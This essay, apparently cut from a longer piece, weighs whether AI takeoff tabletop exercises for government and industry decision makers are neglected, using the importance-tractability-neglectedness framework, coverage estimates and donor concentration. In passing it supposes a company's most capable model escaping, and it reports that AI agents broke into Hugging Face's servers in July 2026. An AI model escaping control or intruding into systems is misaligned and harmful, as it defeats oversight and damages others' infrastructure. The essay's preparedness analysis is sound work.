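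A better plan may not lead to better decisions, and there has been no takeoff in which to compare decision makers who did an exercise with those who didn't. That comparison is difficult even after a real emergency. Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed and interviewed health staff who had responded to the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing. According to Ledbury and colleagues, responders credited a recent exercise for their confidence, but it was still hard to show that attending had changed how they performed. Smaller AI incidents could provide a partial test if researchers had recorded in advance who had taken part in an exercise.

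Drawing lots can't work for a president or the head of a leading AI company, because there are too few of them and they are unlikely to wait a year. Instead, before the session, they could write down what they would do in the first hour after learning that a company's most capable model had escaped. Six months later, someone could ask them again without showing them their first answer. Getting the same answer, with the same gaps, would suggest that the session had little lasting effect, though a different answer could have many causes besides the session.

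## How to judge whether the work is neglected

On October 17, 2024, Yanni Kyriacos posted *It is time to start war gaming for AGI* on the EA Forum. Kyriacos co-founded and directs AI Safety ANZ, a group that holds meetups in Australia and New Zealand, and had heard a podcast interview with Barton Gellman of the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute. In May and June 2024, the center had run five tabletop exercises in which an authoritarian candidate had won the US presidency. The post proposed similar exercises on AGI for key decision makers from government and industry, run by either a new organisation or an existing one.

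The Brennan Center's 175 participants included Republicans and Democrats, former governors, former cabinet members, retired generals and admirals, and business executives. They played cabinet secretaries, military commanders, judges and journalists, among others. So within two months, one organisation had gathered people from both parties who were more senior than most players in takeoff exercises. But most of the politicians and officers had already left office, so the Brennan Center gave practice to few people who could have given orders at the time.

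Kyriacos expected competent AI agents within two years and feared that people working on AI safety would be unprepared for them. By July 2026, AI agents were capable enough to break into Hugging Face's servers, so the expectation was reasonable. If it was right, the effort of running a few exercises was small compared with the harm of waiting for somebody else to organise them.

A commenter, identified only as Caleb by another participant, replied that at least two efforts to run takeoff exercises with decision makers already existed, so the work was valuable but not "particularly neglected". There is a good case for this view, because a new organisation would have had to write scenarios, train facilitators and earn officials' trust, and would then have invited many of the same officials. A donor might have achieved more by supporting one of the existing teams or by funding work on AI risk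 that nobody was doing.

The next commenter, apparently Kyriacos since a later commenter addressed a suggestion to "@yanni", asked why two efforts should be enough and whether many national governments should hold such exercises. Two is a small number when dozens of governments and several AI companies might have to make decisions during a takeoff. In the remaining comments, people mentioned Intelligence Rising and the study of its 43 games, but nobody answered the question. Answering it would have required saying how many efforts would be enough and what they were supposed to achieve.

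### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

"Neglected" has a fairly exact meaning in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how people can do the most good with their money and time. In *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs*, Karnofsky (2013) described looking for causes to recommend to large donors. He wanted causes where philanthropic funding and presence were unusually low relative to the problem's importance, its tractability (how much progress people could make on it) and the opportunities for work on it. By this definition, a count of organisers alone can't show whether a field is neglected or crowded.

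Owen Cotton-Barratt, who later took part in the 2017 role-play that grew into Intelligence Rising, turned this into a formula in 2014. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours adopted it, according to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, an entry on the framework's history. The three factors are:

- importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
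- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person or dollar

Multiplying the three factors cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per extra person or dollar. Suppose solving 1 percent of a problem does 10 units of good, and a 1 percent increase in resources solves 0.1 percent of the problem. If 20 people work on it, one more is a 5 percent increase, which does 10 × 0.1 × 5 = 5 units of good. If 200 people work on it, one more is a 0.5 percent increase, which does half a unit.

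A large field can still need more money. In a rough example, Cotton-Barratt assumed that the world spends $5 billion a year on nuclear fusion, that success would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is a 50 percent chance of success by the time total spending has grown a hundredfold. Each extra dollar would then produce about $22 of benefit, even though thousands of people already work on fusion. RAND's hundreds of sessions likewise don't show that there are enough takeoff exercises, because that depends on how much good the next one would do.

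### What a third effort adds, and a twenty-first

Most uses of the framework assume diminishing returns. Cotton-Barratt argued that in a field with many different problems, the total benefit grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources, so each doubling adds about the same benefit. If all efforts are the same size, the third adds ln(3/2) = 0.41 units of benefit and the 21st adds ln(21/20) = 0.05, about an eighth as much.

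This rule supports Kyriacos. Going from one effort to two adds 0.69 units, and a third effort of equal size would have added almost 60 percent as much as the second. Anyone who was glad of the second effort therefore had little reason to call a third unnecessary.

Cotton-Barratt derived the logarithm by imagining a field whose problems range from easy to thousands of times harder, where the hard problems are not noticeably more valuable than the easy ones. People solve the easy problems early, so each further success takes more work. New drugs seem to fit this pattern. The number of approvals in the United States has grown roughly linearly, while spending on research has grown exponentially.

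The rule is less reliable when a field is very young. Cotton-Barratt cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root in young ones. With a square root, a third effort adds about three times as much as a twenty-first, compared with about eight times with a logarithm. Takeoff exercises are a young field, so the value of each additional effort may fall more slowly than the logarithm implies.

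The rule also fits exercises meant to find something out better than exercises meant to train officials. Organisers who use a game to find something out face many different problems, each of which needs solving only once. Training is different because every official needs a session, much as every family at risk of malaria needs a bednet, and Cotton-Barratt distinguishes handing out bednets from searching for a solution. Findings also last, so all past games count when we judge how much is left to discover. Trained officials leave, so only recent games count when we judge how many officials are prepared.

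### Where the rule fails

A new organiser has costs before the first session. Suppose a team needs $500,000 to write and test a scenario and hire facilitators, and then $10,000 for each session. With $600,000, one new team could run ten sessions, but two new teams with $300,000 each couldn't run any. An existing team could run 60 sessions with the same money. If real costs are similar to these, Caleb's reply was good advice for a donor who only wanted more sessions.

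Senior people's time, rather than money, may limit how many sessions they attend. If a cabinet secretary is willing to spend two hours a year on an AI exercise, a second organiser can only take those hours from the first. The forum post *Scaling wargaming for global catastrophic risks with AI* (2025) presents a chatbot that runs wargames. Such tools may solve the shortage of facilitators, but they don't increase the time senior people have available.

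Counting efforts also treats them as equal, though a single game with the national security adviser could matter more than fifty with students. Cotton-Barratt's argument doesn't apply to fields where some successes are far larger than others, because progress there comes in jumps. Exercises for heads of government may be such a field, since a hundred failed invitations would achieve nothing and one acceptance could then matter more than everything before it.

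Independent replication can make an additional team more valuable than the logarithm suggests. Under the same statistical correction we used for Intelligence Rising, again with an illustrative likeness of 0.2 between games run by the same team, forty games by one team count as between four and five independent games. Forty games by four teams running ten each count as about 14, so the additional teams could triple what we learn from the same number of games. They would need to write their own scenarios and recruit through their own contacts, since a team that borrowed RAND's would mostly repeat RAND's results.

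Finally, a field may be neglected for a good reason. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* counts neglect in a problem's favour only if others neglect it for bad reasons. An agency might avoid takeoff exercises because its staff think superintelligence is science fiction, in which case the gap is probably worth filling. But if it avoids them because people it trusts have played and learned nothing, organisers should improve the game before inviting more people.

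### Critics of neglectedness

Michael Dickens argued in *Evaluation Frameworks* (2016) that donors want to know the marginal impact of their money, and that the three factors are only a proxy for it. Arepo, a forum user, argued in *Against neglectedness* (2017) that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight. Other critics have pointed out that a proper estimate of tractability would already account for earlier workers having solved the easiest problems, so adding points for neglectedness counts the same thing twice.

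Defenders can reply that the formula is true by definition, since its terms cancel, and that it divides a hard question into easier ones. Counting the people working on a problem is much easier than estimating directly what one more would achieve. 80,000 Hours agrees that informal use of the framework can lead to double counting, which is one reason it published exact definitions. Even with these definitions, someone still has to estimate how much of the problem more resources would solve.

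For problems with constant or increasing returns, William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder proposed replacing neglectedness with "leverage", which describes how existing work affects the value of additional work. Leverage suits exercises with high fixed costs. Once a team has a tested scenario and an official's trust, its next session costs less, so earlier work raises the value of more work instead of lowering it.

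The framework is unlikely to settle close cases, even for people who accept it. 80,000 Hours scores problems on a scale where two points stand for a tenfold difference, and is reasonably confident in a comparison only when the totals differ by at least four points, or a hundredfold. The eightfold gap between a third effort and a twenty-first is less than two points. So knowing whether there are two organisers or twenty would rarely be enough on its own to decide where a donor should give.

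The critics' most useful lesson for takeoff exercises is the title of a 2023 post by Linda Linsefors, listed on the EA Forum: "There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems". GiveWell's *Potential U.S. policy focus areas* gives the example of American immigration policy, where the field looked crowded because many groups were fighting over it, but hardly any donors were supporting migration as a way for people to escape poverty. Similarly, the many exercises on AI and cyberattacks can make AI exercises look plentiful even if few senior people have practised for a takeoff.

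### Coverage instead of a count

Unlike a count of organisers, an estimate of coverage would show what share of the people who would make or shape decisions in a takeoff have practised, and how recently. Suppose a government has 2,000 such people, and organisers fill each of 700 seats at random from this group. Some people will play more than once, so the expected share who play at least once is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^700, or about 30 percent.

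If a quarter of the 2,000 leave their posts every year and people who haven't played replace them, coverage falls quickly unless the organisers keep running exercises.

| Seats filled at random | Share reached | Still in post after one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 30% | 22% | 12% |
| 1,400 | 50% | 38% | 21% |
| 2,800 | 75% | 57% | 32% |

Doubling the seats from 700 to 1,400 raises coverage by 21 percentage points. Doubling them again to 2,800 takes twice as many new seats and raises it by another 25 points. To keep coverage at 30 percent, organisers would need to fill about 200 seats a year, or roughly 15 sessions. A programme that stopped after a successful first year would lose more than half its coverage by the fourth year.

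Real invitations aren't random, so organisers who invite people through recommendations should expect lower coverage than the table suggests. If all 700 seats were filled from the 1,000 people most interested in AI, the exercises would reach about half of that group, or 25 percent of the total.

The share of decision makers who need to have played an exercise depends on what the exercise is for. Suppose 30 percent have played and ten people, chosen at random, meet in a crisis. There is a 97 percent chance that at least one of them has played, which may be enough if the group only needs someone to ask who can shut the model down. But if an important decision depends on three particular people and all three need the experience, the chance that they all have it is less than 3 percent.

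### Who is short of practice

Coverage differs greatly between groups of decision makers. 80,000 Hours warns that people can make a problem look more neglected by defining it narrowly. For example, takeoff exercises for Norwegian mayors are surely rare, but mayors wouldn't decide much in a takeoff. The groups below matter because each would make important decisions or help others make better ones.

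**US national security staff** have had the most practice. If RAND has run 200 sessions and officials filled a third of the seats, as they did in Robot Insurgency, then officials have filled about 800 to 950 seats. That would be enough to reach 33 to 38 percent of a group of 2,000 if everyone who attended were still in office, but some have left. Many of the remaining people are probably harder to attract because they don't work on AI or don't believe in a takeoff. Another organiser would add little by using RAND's format and contacts, but considerably more by bringing in sceptics or having a team play China and reject the group's proposals. This work is not very neglected, but it needs to continue because of staff turnover.

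**Legislators** would have to provide money and legal authority, possibly within days. No serving member of Congress is known to have played a takeoff exercise, but some joined a wargame about Taiwan, so members will come if the subject is familiar and the invitation is good. Seating all 535 members would take 45 sessions of 12, but five sessions could seat the leaders of both chambers and of the committees most involved. A new organiser would need sponsors from both parties, which the Brennan Center's exercises suggest is possible. It would also need a scenario about legislators' own choices, such as whether to give a president emergency powers over data centres. Such an organiser would be valuable, particularly while AI companies are doing so much to educate Congress.

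No head of government is known to have played a takeoff exercise while in office. This gap is large, but only the few people with access to such leaders can close it. Extra money or facilitators would hardly help, and another independent group would probably add nothing unless someone close to a president or prime minister had asked for the session. It is more realistic to run an exercise after an election, when future ministers have time and expect briefings, as with the American flu exercise of January 2017. The next change of US president is due in January 2029, very close to Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research. Organisers would have to prepare a session for that transition well before the election, for both parties' candidates.

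**Company executives** may need less outside help to practise, since they can call a meeting and run an exercise the same afternoon. Outsiders can't tell whether any of these exercises has covered a takeoff. Executives have reason to keep sensitive plans from an outside organiser, and even more reason to keep them from a rival in the same exercise. A new group could add something if it promised strict confidentiality and wrote scenarios that a company's own staff might avoid, such as one where the chief executive is hiding a safety problem. If the relevant people are the top four at each of five companies, two ordinary sessions would cover them all. This makes the lack of known takeoff exercises more striking, though companies may have run many privately.

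Joint sessions between companies and governments are probably the clearest gap. CISA and Sunnylands have brought the two sides together, but few other organisers can. Companies worry about what regulators will do with anything they admit, and officials can't share classified information with everyone in the room. A new group that both sides trusted could have the actual company staff and officials work out who reports what, and how soon, when a model's abilities double in a month. They could test the arrangement with a telephone call the following week. Participants wouldn't need to agree about superintelligence, because a fast reporting channel would also help in an ordinary cyberattack.

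**Governments outside the West** appear in many scenarios, but Westerners usually play them. Little is known about how much practice these governments' own officials get. Outsiders can offer only limited help, because a Chinese official has little reason to discuss a crisis candidly at an event run by an American organisation with a long history of military research. Another American group would therefore add little, but a team based in the region, working in the local language and with local sponsors, could add a lot even with a handful of sessions. It could work with officials in Taiwan, or in countries that expect to host large data centres, and tell Western designers what they get wrong about foreign governments.

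Evaluation is the most neglected part of the work. No organiser has published a study of the exercises' lasting effects. The main obstacles are confidentiality and getting organisers to cooperate, since they have little to gain from a disappointing result. An independent evaluator could be very small, because RAND and others already run the sessions and invite the players. Suppose, for illustration, that organisers spend $2 million a year on sessions, and there is an even chance that half the money goes to formats that teach nothing. A $200,000 study that reliably identified those formats would let organisers redirect $500,000 a year on average. It would also help with every other gap, since nobody knows yet whether legislators would learn more from a game than from a good briefing.

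### A few donors behind many sessions

A field can hold many exercises and still depend on very few funding decisions. RAND's Robot Insurgency report names eight philanthropic sources, but they are not all independent of one another. Two of them are Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy. According to Karnofsky, Good Ventures worked closely with GiveWell Labs, which later became Open Philanthropy, on a largely shared agenda. Open Philanthropy also made neglectedness a test for donors, and it has helped pay for the RAND programme that made takeoff exercises less neglected.

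If one or two donors lost interest, the number of sessions might fall sharply, and coverage would soon fall too. RAND is partly protected because it also uses its own income. A smaller charity would have less time to find new money, and its facilitators might take other jobs before it found any.

The donors may also share a view of AI that affects which exercises exist, because people who think a takeoff is likely have the strongest reason to pay for rehearsing one. A sceptical official may notice that the donors, the designers and many of the players were all worried about AI before the game began, though this doesn't mean the donors influence the findings.

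Another donor wouldn't necessarily increase total funding. Cotton-Barratt points out that new money may attract other funders by showing that an area is worthwhile, or may lead them to put their own money elsewhere. A donation to RAND for ordinary sessions could lead other funders to give elsewhere, since RAND has run many of these sessions without it. A donation for a joint session or an evaluation is less likely to replace money that others planned to give.

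Government funding would reduce dependence on philanthropists and probably help with access, but departments might keep the results secret or avoid scenarios in which they perform badly. A foundation with no particular interest in AI risk might be a better sponsor for an evaluation. If the evaluation found that officials had changed their plans after an exercise, people who distrust the current donors would have more reason to believe the finding.
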